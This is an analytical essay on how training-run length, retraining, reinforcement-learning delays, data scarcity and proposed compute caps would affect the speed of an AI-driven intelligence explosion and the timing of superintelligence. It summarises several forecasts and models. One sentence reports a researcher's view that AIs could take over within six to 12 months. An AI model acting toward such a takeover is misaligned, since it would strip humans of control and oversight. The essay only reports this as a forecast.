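Reinforcement learning adds its own delay, because the model must write each attempt one word fragment at a time before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, notes that an attempt can run to thousands or even millions of fragments.

*FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a run on software engineering tasks in which each update used about 1,024 attempts and took 22 minutes on average. At that speed, 1,000 updates would take 16 days.

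A few slow attempts take up much of the time. *Heddle* (2026) found that the slowest attempt in its coding tasks took more than four times as long as the median one, and in the simplest set-up every chip has to wait for it. According to *BatchGen* (2026), generating attempts takes 60 to 80 per cent of training time, and the last eight or fewer attempts can account for 30 to 80 per cent of that. Using the idle chips for these last attempts made generation only 5 to 10 per cent faster. So more chips can produce more attempts at once, but they do little to speed up a long one.

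Longer tasks make this worse. *KLong* (2026) trained a model for tasks that can take more than 12 hours, and called reinforcement learning on complete attempts infeasible. If each of 1,000 updates had to wait 12 hours for attempts to finish, training would take 500 days. With week-long attempts, it would take about 19 years.

Developers have several ways to avoid such waits, all of which have costs.

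- They can stop attempts early. KLong's developers began with short time limits and raised them in stages, so the model learned from unfinished work.
- They can start more attempts than they need. *T1* (2026) describes launching 560 for a batch of 512 and cancelling the slowest, but those came mostly from the hardest kinds of task, so the model got less practice at exactly those.
- They can let new attempts begin while old ones are still running. This keeps the chips busy, but by the time a long attempt ends, it comes from an outdated version of the model.

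The wait also depends on the AI's speed rather than a person's. An AI that does a week of human work in an hour can practise on week-long projects with a delay of only an hour. But if a research project includes a three-day experiment, thinking faster doesn't shorten the experiment. This could be a serious obstacle to training AIs on complete research projects, unless they can learn most of what they need from projects with very small experiments.

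### Failures, restarts and tests

With all 870,000 chips, the company in the earlier example could finish pretraining in 27 days and 1,000 reinforcement learning updates in another 16 days. The whole run would take about six weeks if nothing went wrong.

Failures usually interrupt large training runs. Sevilla and colleagues cite the logbook for Meta's 2022 model OPT, whose developers couldn't train on 128 machines for more than a day or two at a time because of failures. If each machine held eight chips and failures per chip were as common today, a run on 200,000 chips would stop every 7 to 15 minutes. Hardware and software for recovery have improved since then, but large runs still need frequent saved copies and automatic restarts.

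Spreading a run over more chips doesn't reduce this loss, because the number of failures depends on total chip-hours, which stay the same. If a run has 2,000 failures and loses five minutes to each, it loses about a week in total, whether it was meant to take 117 days or 27.

Set-up problems can also cause delays. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes training Solar Open, a model with 102 billion weights, on 60 machines. Starting the run once took more than eight hours because the programs that loaded the data were blocking each other. Training speed also dropped by 22 per cent when the developers went from 16 machines to 60, and they had to adjust the set-up repeatedly to recover it. An AI could probably diagnose such faults much faster than people, but it would still have to run the system to see whether a repair worked.

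Testing a finished model can take longer than training it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then spent about seven months testing and adjusting it before releasing it in March 2023. A company that wanted its new model mainly for research could start using it internally much sooner, so only the tests needed before internal use would delay the next round of discoveries.

Those tests may take longer as models become more dangerous. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that stricter security for the systems where it trains and tests models had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had to check its research workloads one by one before resuming them. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused parts of its work on Astra.

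## How retraining changes the speed of an intelligence explosion

In a software intelligence explosion, a company would have to wait weeks for a large training run and tests each time it upgraded the AIs doing its research. Tom Davidson estimated the effect of this delay in a March 2025 research note for Forethought, which he describes as rough. He concluded that retraining would slow an explosion but not stop it.

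### Spending a doubling on speed

Davidson estimates N, the number of times software has to double before the pace of progress doubles. If N is 5 and software doubles once a month at first, it will be doubling twice a month after five doublings and four times a month after ten. When he leaves out retraining, his rough median for N is 5, though he thinks it could be as low as 2 or higher than 10.

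Retraining adds a second step to each round of progress. AI researchers first improve the software, then train a new model that uses it. For a round to take half as long, both steps have to take half as long. Five doublings of software efficiency halve the research time. A sixth halves the training time, because an equally capable model then needs only half the compute. The company uses this sixth doubling to train faster instead of making the model more capable.

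The pace therefore doubles after N + 1 software doublings instead of N, and the number of doublings needed rises by a factor of

(N + 1) / N = 1 + 1/N

The table shows what this means if software doubles once a month at first and the pace rises smoothly.

| N | Extra doublings needed | Months until the pace doubles, without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.7 | 1.4 |
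| 2 | 50% | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 20% | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 10% | 7.2 | 7.9 |

Retraining always adds one doubling to the number an intelligence explosion would otherwise need, which is a 20% increase if it would have needed five and a 100% increase if it would have needed one. So retraining slows an explosion most if it would otherwise have been extremely fast.

A company can keep looking for better methods while it trains a model, but Davidson treats the two steps as strictly separate, which makes his estimate of progress slightly too slow. His assumption that training time can keep halving is more doubtful, because better methods don't shorten safety tests or practice tasks that include slow experiments.

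Eth and Davidson approach the same problem by adding up the lengths of the training runs. If methods become 30 times as efficient, a company can make its next run a third as long and still give the new model ten times the effective compute. Suppose the first run takes two months and each later one takes a fraction k of the time of the one before. Not counting research, the runs then take less than 2 / (1 − k) months in total, however many there are. That limit is 20 months if k is 0.9 and eight months if k is 0.75.

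An endless series of runs isn't realistic. With k at 0.75, the twentieth run would last about six hours, less time than Solar Open's run once needed to start. But this limit hardly affects the total, because the first five runs account for six of the eight months.

A delay that shrinks as research speeds up has a very different effect from one that stays the same length. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson argued that progress would still accelerate even if a shortage of good training data made every step take, say, 50 per cent longer. Suppose four rounds of research would take 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months. Adding 50 per cent gives 9, 4.5, 2.3 and 1.1 months, so each round still takes half as long as the last. Adding a three-month training run to each of the original times gives 9, 6, 4.5 and 3.8 months. These rounds also get shorter,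 but none can take less than three months.

### Starting with a 100-day run

Davidson also built a spreadsheet model, which gives much longer delays. It starts with an AI that can do all AI research and has just finished training. The training run took 100 days and used 10²⁹ FLOP, about 200 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. With the AI labour available on the first day, software would double in about 35 days, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025.

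In one version, every discovery makes the AI researchers more productive immediately. This is realistic for better prompts, better tools and cheaper inference. In the other version, half the compute goes to research and half to training the AI further, and the AI's productivity depends on the total effective compute of its training so far. Little happens at first, because a few weeks of extra training add little to a run that has already lasted 100 days. According to Davidson's table, the total has grown to 1.6 times its starting value after 60 days, 2.5 times after 100 days and 13 times after 200 days. (His text gives a hundredfold increase after 200 days, which doesn't match the table.)

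The next table shows how long software takes to become infinitely good. Real software would reach some limit first, so the figures are best read as the length of the explosion.

| N | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 100 days | With retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | Not given |
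| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining makes an intelligence explosion take about three times as long if the first training run took 100 days, and at least twice as long if it took 30 days. Davidson concluded that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs are already much shorter when it begins, or improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large.

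The earlier calculation gave a delay of only about 20 per cent because training runs in it get shorter as progress speeds up. By the time progress is ten times as fast as today, a three-month run would have shrunk to about nine days. The spreadsheet starts at the same pace, but with a 100-day run. The earlier calculation is therefore the better estimate if AI takes over research gradually and companies shorten their runs along the way, and the spreadsheet is better if full automation comes as a surprise.

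Davidson's explanation doesn't mention that the version with retraining also has only half as much compute for research. That alone would double the length of the explosion, even if new models appeared instantly. With a 30-day first run, then, most of the delay may come from sharing the chips rather than from waiting for training to finish.

Real retraining would also slow progress more than the spreadsheet implies, because the spreadsheet adds new training to the old and never starts from scratch. If a company used half its chips to train a new model from scratch for 100 days, its methods would have to be twice as efficient just to match the model it already had. OpenAI trained OpenAI Five by improving its old weights, much as the spreadsheet assumes, and it performed much worse than the system that OpenAI trained from scratch. Davidson mentions that Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the study of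 limits on spreading out a run, made a version of the spreadsheet with training from scratch, but Davidson doesn't give its results.

### How many runs would be fastest

Neither calculation shows whether a company should stop for one run, two or ten. The following example uses invented numbers to explore this.

Let R be all the research done so far, starting at 1, and let the software level be

S = R^1.2

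so that doubling the total amount of research makes software about 2.3 times as good. AI researchers add one unit of research a month at first. After that, their speed is proportional to the software level of the latest model the company has trained, so discoveries don't help them until a run is finished. Each run takes three months, and research stops while it lasts. The company wants ten software doublings, which means S has to reach 1,024 and R has to reach about 322.

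If the only training run comes at the end, the original researchers have to do all the work at one unit a month. This takes more than 26 years, and the run adds three months.

With two runs, the company finishes soonest if it pauses research for the first run when R reaches about 15, after 14 months. The new model works about 26 times as fast as the old one (15^1.2 ≈ 26), so it finishes the remaining research in 12 months instead of 308. The second run then builds the final model. The table shows the results for different numbers of runs, with the best timing for each.

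| Runs | Research (months) | Training (months) | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 321.5 | 3 | 324.5 |
| 2 | 25.9 | 6 | 31.9 |
| 3 | 12.3 | 9 | 21.3 |
| 4 | 8.7 | 12 | 20.7 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 15 | 22.1 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 30 | 34.9 |

Each training run delays research by three months but gives the company faster researchers afterwards. A second run saves almost 300 months of research, a third saves about 14, and a fourth saves 3.6, slightly more than the delay it causes. A fifth saves only 1.6 months, less than the delay, so it isn't worth doing. If runs took one month instead of three, the best plan would be about five runs in 12 months.

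Research done while a model is training would come too late to change that model's recipe, but its discoveries could go into the next model. It would therefore help a company that does several training runs, but not a company that does only one.

### What would make one run enough

The single run does so badly because the first generation of AI has to make every discovery itself, and discoveries keep getting harder. The plan looks much better if any one of several assumptions changes.

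| Change to the example | One run (months) | Two runs | Three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 324.5 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| First researchers are 10 times as fast | 35.2 | 8.6 | 10.2 |
| First researchers are 100 times as fast | 6.2 | 6.3 | 9.1 |
| Half of the doublings help at once | 25.7 | 14.4 | 15.2 |
| All of the doublings help at once | 6.4 | 9.4 | 12.4 |
| Only three doublings are needed | 7.7 | 8.5 | 11.1 |

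Faster researchers have less to gain from an upgrade, because they can finish the search before the upgrade makes up for the time its training run takes. But they would have to be about 100 times as fast as in the original example for one run to be as good as two. The first software doubling, which takes about 24 days in that example, would then take less than six hours. Even if AIs could think that fast, most experiments would take longer than that.

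Improvements that need no retraining are a more promising way to avoid large runs. In the fourth row, AI researchers become four times as fast after the first four software doublings, without waiting for a new model that is 16 times as fast. Two runs are then the best choice. If every discovery helped immediately, all the research would take 3.4 months, and the single run at the end would take almost half the total time. The one-run view therefore depends partly on many improvements needing no large run, so that the first AI researchers can get better as they work.

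In the last row, the target is only eight times the original software level, so a company could reach it before its researchers became badly outdated.

The example may also exaggerate how much each new run would help. It assumes that a newly trained model is good at using the methods its predecessor invented, which Forethought gives a reason to doubt. Today's models learned about the transformer from the original paper and from many thousands of tutorials, discussions and programs that people wrote. A method that AI invented last month would have no such material, and current AI needs many more examples than a person does to learn something new. The AIs doing the research could write the material themselves, but this would take compute and might teach the next model less well than human writing does. Davidson calls this a "paradigm tax" and expects companies to deal with it by finding ways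 for AI to learn from fewer examples. Until then, some of the newly trained models could be worse at using the latest methods than at using older methods.

### How fast and how far

The number of large training runs matters less if most of the speed comes from the moment AI takes over research, which Davidson and Houlden (2025) assume is probably the case in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Their model starts when AI can replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally able AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, and it keeps the stock of chips constant from then on. They draw thousands of combinations of these inputs at random.

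| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Software doublings for each doubling of total research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Doublings of the pace for each doubling of AI labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Room for better software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Each software doubling then takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and progress accelerates. Davidson and Houlden also assume that r falls steadily as software approaches its limit, so any acceleration eventually ends.

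The earlier figure of N = 5 comes from their formula, N = 1 / (p(1 − 1/r)), which gives a value between 5 and 6 if p is 0.3 and r is 2.5. But 2.5 is roughly the median r only among cases in which progress accelerates. With the overall median of 1.2, N is 20. Retraining would then raise the number of doublings by only 5 per cent, but there would be very little acceleration for it to delay.

Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently been doubling every three months. This is much faster than the usual estimates for training efficiency because Davidson and Houlden also include post-training and the extra value of more capable models. With an eightfold speed-up, the first doubling takes about 11 days. With all four inputs at their medians, the formula gives about 26 software doublings in the first year. The pace rises from 8 to about 9 times the recent rate in the first three months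 and then falls.

They convert software progress into overall AI progress by assuming that better software and more compute have recently contributed equally. On that basis, 26 software doublings equal a little more than three years of overall progress. The next table gives the probabilities from all their simulations.

| Version | 3 years of progress within 1 year | 3 years within 4 months | 10 years within 1 year | 10 years within 4 months |
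|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without retraining | 56% | 41% | 17% | 12% |
| With retraining | 57% | 41% | 19% | 14% |
| AI takes over research gradually | 59% | 48% | 32% | 24% |

The simulations include retraining by replacing N with N + 1, as in Davidson's first calculation. This makes a very fast explosion slightly more likely, which seems odd. Part of the difference may be chance, since the version without retraining gives 18 per cent instead of 17 elsewhere in the paper. But the change also makes any slowdown more gradual, because companies can make training runs longer when progress slows. In many of the simulations, progress slows either from the start or after a short acceleration.

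These results are only weak evidence that training time doesn't matter. Davidson and Houlden say their initial speed-up already accounts for training time, but one of their methods for estimating that speed-up is an economic formula that includes only labour, experiment compute and the difficulty of finding ideas. If the first doublings each take 11 days and a training run still takes 100, researchers would complete about nine doublings before they could use any that need a new model. The retraining version leaves out this initial wait, which caused most of the problems in Davidson's 100-day spreadsheet.

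The gradual version is more dramatic mainly because it starts earlier, at a point when Davidson and Houlden assume software has more room to improve and ideas are easier to find. They call the whole exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The limit on software is especially uncertain, and Davidson accepted in an online discussion that its range should be much wider than the one he used.

Their forecast is slower than AI 2027's, which they equate to roughly ten years of progress in 13 months. They give about a 20 per cent chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's. They think 30 years of progress in one year would require a major change in how AI works, or software with far more room to improve than they expect.

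The estimate of r could also be too high. If software improves only half as fast at a fixed run size, r would halve, which Forethought thinks could prevent acceleration altogether. But Davidson and Houlden had already lowered r from 3 to 1.7 for much the same reason, before lowering it further to 1.2, so halving it again may count the same problem twice.

Davidson and Houlden's inputs also change the answer to the invented example. The example has the same r of 1.2, but in it, doubling the AI researchers' software level doubles their speed. In Davidson and Houlden's model, doubling AI labour makes progress only 23 per cent faster at the median, because researchers duplicate each other's work and share a fixed supply of experiment compute. Upgrading the researchers therefore speeds up progress much less than it does in the example.

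The difficulty of finding new ideas also rises more slowly in their model. If the researchers never improved, each software doubling would take 19 per cent longer than the last, compared with 78 per cent in the invented example. With these values and the same 24 days for the first doubling, ten doublings take about 22 months with one run, 16.5 with two and 18 with three. So one or two runs could be close to the best choice even if no discovery helped before retraining. This result depends heavily on how much is lost when more researchers work in parallel, and Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence on that.

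## What each answer implies for when superintelligence arrives

When superintelligence arrives depends on when AI takes over AI research and how long superintelligence takes after that. The dispute about large training runs is mostly about the second question. Until AI can do the research, companies will probably keep training larger models, whether or not they think large runs will be needed later.

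### When AI could take over the research

The AI Futures Project, which includes Kokotajlo and Lifland, forecasts two milestones. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Roughly speaking, it has a superhuman AI researcher when it would rather rely on AIs alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

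Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but changed how they make them. In their model, an automated coder arrives once effective compute reaches a certain level, so larger runs and better methods both bring it closer. They used to set that level partly from time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

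But nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder would need. Lifland and colleagues now prefer coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up a company's engineers. They extrapolate the uplift minus one, so going from 1.5 times as fast to twice as fast counts as a doubling.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts sharply earlier in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. They calculated that this put the world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, giving a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, all of them thought one would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down.

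They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. The METR estimate is also very uncertain, since METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration, it could have sped things up by a factor of anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.5.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50 per cent likely, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He notes that the measurements are noisy and that small differences in acceleration can shift the date a lot. He also reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AIs could take over within six to 12 months.

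People sometimes mean different things by superintelligence. Mowshowitz uses the word for a system that can fully automate AI research, and the second part of the forecast begins with such a system. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports for Defense One that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, but that date could refer to either the start or the end of that part.

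Forecasters were much more cautious a year earlier. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 METR survey on whether the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) gave it 8 per cent. They answered before most of the evidence from 2026 existed.

### Would progress sustain itself?

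AI could take over research without causing an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues worked out how much AI has to help with research for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7.

Their condition multiplies three quantities, and progress sustains itself if the product is above 1.

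- **Return to research.** Training efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year, so this is about 1.
- **Effect of efficiency on capability.** Each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the index. On the logarithmic scale in the formula, this is 6.5.
- **Effect of capability on research.** This is the share by which one extra point increases research effort, and nobody has measured it well.

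The third quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point. This means that if better methods double efficiency, which adds 4.5 points, that gain has to at least double the research effort.

To estimate the actual productivity gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9 per cent per point, compounded. At 15 per cent per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

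Cunningham's team thinks the staff very probably exaggerated, so the true average may be below 9 per cent. But that average covers more than a year, and the gain from each point has probably been rising. The acceleration METR reported in November fits this but doesn't show that the threshold has been crossed, because Anthropic's chip supply was also growing.

The same paper also estimates the figure another way, which makes the threshold look harder to reach. It multiplies the share of research spending used to run AI researchers by a number for how much a more capable AI is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Older studies put that number between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach 15 per cent, leaving the other half for people, experiments and final runs. At 0.15, the whole budget wouldn't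 be quite enough. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but it didn't publish the share.

A shortage of training compute could raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues list training compute as a bottleneck, but their estimate of the return to research comes from a period when training runs kept growing. By the earlier estimates, methods improved 1.6 to 2.3 times more slowly at a fixed run size. Dividing the return by those factors raises the threshold from 15 per cent to between 25 and 35 per cent. A shortage of experiment compute would reduce the 9 per cent figure, because a better AI researcher gains little without enough chips to run its experiments. It wouldn't change the threshold, because Cunningham and colleagues already count experiment compute as part of research effort.

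In a METR test, AI agents tried to speed up the training of the small NanoGPT model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but mostly stopped finding them after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up, but their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, and newer agents may keep finding improvements for longer. Still, this is a bad sign for a plan that relies on AI finding dozens of improvements on small models.

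### What a second model leaves out

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two ways AI can help research. AI can learn to do more of the tasks (capability), or do more work per unit of compute on tasks it can already do (efficiency). An intelligence explosion needs both. If only efficiency improves, the people doing the remaining tasks limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more work.

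He calculates a return for each, much like Cunningham's return to research. AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, so efficiency doubles 1.07 times for each doubling of research. For capability, he uses METR's finding that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. With training compute fixed, time horizons would therefore double about every 285 days.

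He then estimates how much research consists of long tasks. By his figures, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still do, which gives a capability return of 3.45. That estimate is based on the 15 tasks in METR's collection that had measured times and took people more than four hours.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the inputs. In 49 per cent of them, both returns were above 1. He says this isn't the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published estimates. His more reliable finding is that efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove almost half the uncertainty about the result.

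He explicitly leaves out training compute and experiment compute, but his figures suggest how including them would change the result. In an appendix, he notes that research inputs have grown about 3.2-fold a year if experiment compute is counted. Counting it means that past progress took more input, so each unit of input achieved less. The last row of the table also assumes that software would improve half as fast if training runs stopped growing, a possibility that Forethought raises.

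| Version | Efficiency return | Capability return |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| With experiment compute | 0.80 | 2.58 |
| With experiment compute and runs of a fixed size | 0.40 | 1.29 |

Either change puts the efficiency return below 1 and rules out an explosion in this model, while the capability return stays above 1. The last row may be too pessimistic, because half the weight in Tadepalli's efficiency estimate comes from falling prices for running AI, which may depend less on the size of training runs. If only the rest slowed down, the efficiency return would be about 0.65. But these adjustments still assume that AI labour can substitute for missing experiments. If it can't, as one of the earlier substitution estimates implies, the real returns are even lower.

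The model is also a poor guide to what happens once AI does every task, because it always leaves some tasks to people. It treats an AI with much better research taste than any human as only a more efficient AI. Greenblatt and the AI 2027 forecasters rely heavily on such an AI, so Tadepalli's result can't settle that part of their argument.

### How long the interval would be

Davidson's spreadsheet gives a rough range for the two faster positions. Its projection ends when software reaches its limits, and the progress made by then may or may not be enough for superintelligence.

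The calculation for the slow position starts from the ten years of progress, at the recent pace, that Davidson and Houlden see in AI 2027's explosion. They assume that half of that progress comes from software. If useful experiments have to be near-frontier and AI labour can't replace them, the supply of chips limits progress, and the ten years of progress would take about ten years. If AI instead makes software progress six times as fast, the limit implied by the American manufacturing study, the overall pace would be 3.5 times the recent one, and the same progress would take about three years.

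The third column of the table assumes that AI takes over research at the end of 2027.

| Position | Time from automated research to superintelligence | Arrival | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new large run | 1 to 8 months | 2028 | Davidson's spreadsheet without retraining |
| Small experiments and a few large runs | 5 to 27 months | Mid-2028 to early 2030 | The same spreadsheet with retraining and a 100-day first run |
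| Large runs throughout | 3 to 10 years | Late 2030 to late 2037 | Ten years of progress, with AI speeding up software by between 1 and 6 times |

These ranges are conditional, and the first two leave out every case in which progress slows down. Progress often slowed in Davidson and Houlden's simulations. AI 2027 allows about six months between the superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence, which is near the fast end of the middle row. Two runs of 117 days would take almost eight months, so a company could finish in six months only with one run or much shorter runs.

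The last row assumes that the supply of chips keeps growing at its recent rate. Cunningham and colleagues put that rate at about 3.3-fold a year but warn that power, capital or the size of the economy could limit it. Local opposition has already led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If progress strictly followed the supply of chips and that supply grew half as fast, ten years would become 20.

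Whether AI takes over research in 2027 or a year later matters more to someone who expects no new large run, because the one-year delay could more than double their expected wait for superintelligence. The delay changes the date only modestly for someone who expects large runs throughout, so they should have changed their forecast much less after the news of November 2026.

That news is also some evidence about the interval itself. If AI has already sped up Anthropic's progress considerably, extra research labour must be of some use even without extra chips, contrary to the strictest version of the slow position. But early gains could come from making better use of experiments the company was already running, and might stop once there is little left to improve in how it uses them.

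Byrnes's version of the no-run position doesn't fit the table well, because the new learning algorithm he has in mind could arrive before language models automate research or long afterwards. The interval he describes may be only weeks, but nobody can say when it would begin.

### Data as a rival bottleneck

A large run also needs suitable training material. Companies currently get much of their best material from people. They pay experts to demonstrate difficult tasks, or they have AI recreate software that people have already written. But training a model to be much better than any human requires material that no human could have produced.

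In September 2026, Forethought used the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best material that people can easily provide. AI has to generate anything better itself. One method is to distil the results of long thinking into the next model, and another is to set problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Both use compute, and better filtering of existing text can't replace them.

Davidson, who wrote the piece, expects this to slow an explosion but not stop it. He doesn't think the amount of data is a serious problem, because better software gets the same result from less data and researchers can reuse data in every experiment. He would be surprised if data problems made an explosion take more than twice as long. Doubling the ranges in the table would give 2 to 16 months without a new large run, and 10 to 54 months with a few of them.

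His argument works only if the delays shrink as research speeds up. This is plausible for material that AIs produce by thinking, since faster AIs produce it faster. It is less plausible for material that has to come from people or slow experiments, because a better AI can't shorten the time it takes to record, say, three months of an expert's work.

Training data is also a problem for the plan with only one or two large runs. If a company trains many generations of models, each can write slightly better training data than the previous one learned from. With a single run, AIs at roughly human level have to prepare the data for a model far more capable than they are. Reinforcement learning helps because the model can improve on its own attempts during the run, but it helps mainly on tasks where a computer can check the results.

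Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the opposing case. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, argues that much of what AI researchers know exists only in their heads or depends on studies nobody has done. AI would have to learn to run huge computing clusters and coordinate dozens of research projects at once, and there is little data on either. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, he says, companies would need months of recordings, and the first attempt to use them wouldn't work. He thinks obstacles like these could add several years to the process.

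TSMC is a weak example here, because a software-driven explosion doesn't require AI to make chips. Reed's point about research skills is stronger. Davidson partly agrees with it, and thinks a lack of data on things like research taste could significantly delay AI taking over research. So data may affect both parts of the forecast, while the number of large runs mainly affects the second.

Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice tasks for several leading AI developers, told Transformer that human expertise is already a major constraint. His company needs specialists in attacking AI systems, and only a few are good enough. He said trying to go too fast produces "slop". But his company works with today's methods, and the optimists expect AI to invent better ones.

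In particular, they expect a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. Forethought argues that such an algorithm would also work well on tasks other than the ones AI used to develop it. For example, the AlphaZero algorithm could learn both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience in each job. Davidson guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

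Sceptics doubt that an algorithm developed on computers would work as well in the rest of the world. Transformer cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's comparison between AlphaZero, which mastered chess in hours, and self-driving cars, which have taken decades because safety limits how quickly developers can try things on real roads. But much of that delay is specific to driving, and superintelligence only has to be better than humans at cognitive tasks.

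Cunningham and colleagues think that, even among cognitive tasks, AI progress may speed up first in work that computers can check, such as coding and mathematics, while AI stays weaker at work that depends on judgement. A company could then have an AI researcher far better than any human, but not yet a superintelligence. By Davidson's guess, the remaining skills would take up to a year longer. The sceptics in Transformer's account think the necessary advances could take five years, 20 years or longer, which would affect the timing far more than whether the company needed one more large training run.

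## What limits on large runs would do to the pace

Governments or companies could try to delay superintelligence by limiting the size of training runs. How much time they would gain depends on which of the three positions is right.

If progress needs large runs throughout, a limit on them would block the search for better methods as well as the final system. Researchers couldn't check which methods work near full size or build the next generation of AI to help them. Once they had used up the improvements that small runs can reveal, progress might almost stop.

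If progress requires only small experiments and one or two large runs, a limit on large runs would block only the last step. Researchers could have developed about half of the methods on Barnett's list with no more compute than GPT-2 took, so much of the search for better methods could continue. Unused discoveries would accumulate, and whoever first broke the limit could apply years of them in a single run. OpenAI's estimated stock of research chips could finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 27 days, which would leave other countries little time to react. Even if everyone complied, better methods would eventually allow a run within the limit to produce a model as capable as those the limit was meant to prevent.

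A limit on large training runs would not affect most progress that needs no new large run. It would have almost no effect on better prompts and tools. DeepSeek's extra training for R1 took only about 10²³ FLOP, so even a strict limit might allow it if the rules counted only the added training. The same rules would restrict more of the much larger reinforcement learning runs at companies such as xAI.

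### A ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Barnett, propose limiting both training runs and research. Under their plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, 1/500 of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The ban would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

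The limit is low because nobody knows what size of run would produce a dangerous model. R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, would already have exceeded it.

The coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. At 25 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would need about eight years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. But they could perform 2 × 10²² FLOP in about two months, and Byrnes thinks that would be enough to train his brain-like AI.

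Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but give three reasons for it.

- **Steady progress.** The compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year, so the coalition would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. At that rate, 16 H100s would shrink to less than one within three years, and ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous.
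- **Sudden jumps.** By the estimate they cite, the transformer reduced the compute needed 7.2-fold, worth almost two years of steady progress. The estimate of 60-fold given earlier would make it worth almost four.
- **New approaches.** A different kind of AI might need far less compute than current models, as Byrnes expects.

Inspectors would check that monitored runs use only approved methods. The coalition would also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. This might be practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

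The plan depends on starting early, because once a company has a model that can do much of AI research, governments have to control how people use it as well as what they train next. Scher and colleagues published their proposal in November 2025, and by August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. Scher and colleagues admit that governments aren't yet willing to sign such an agreement.

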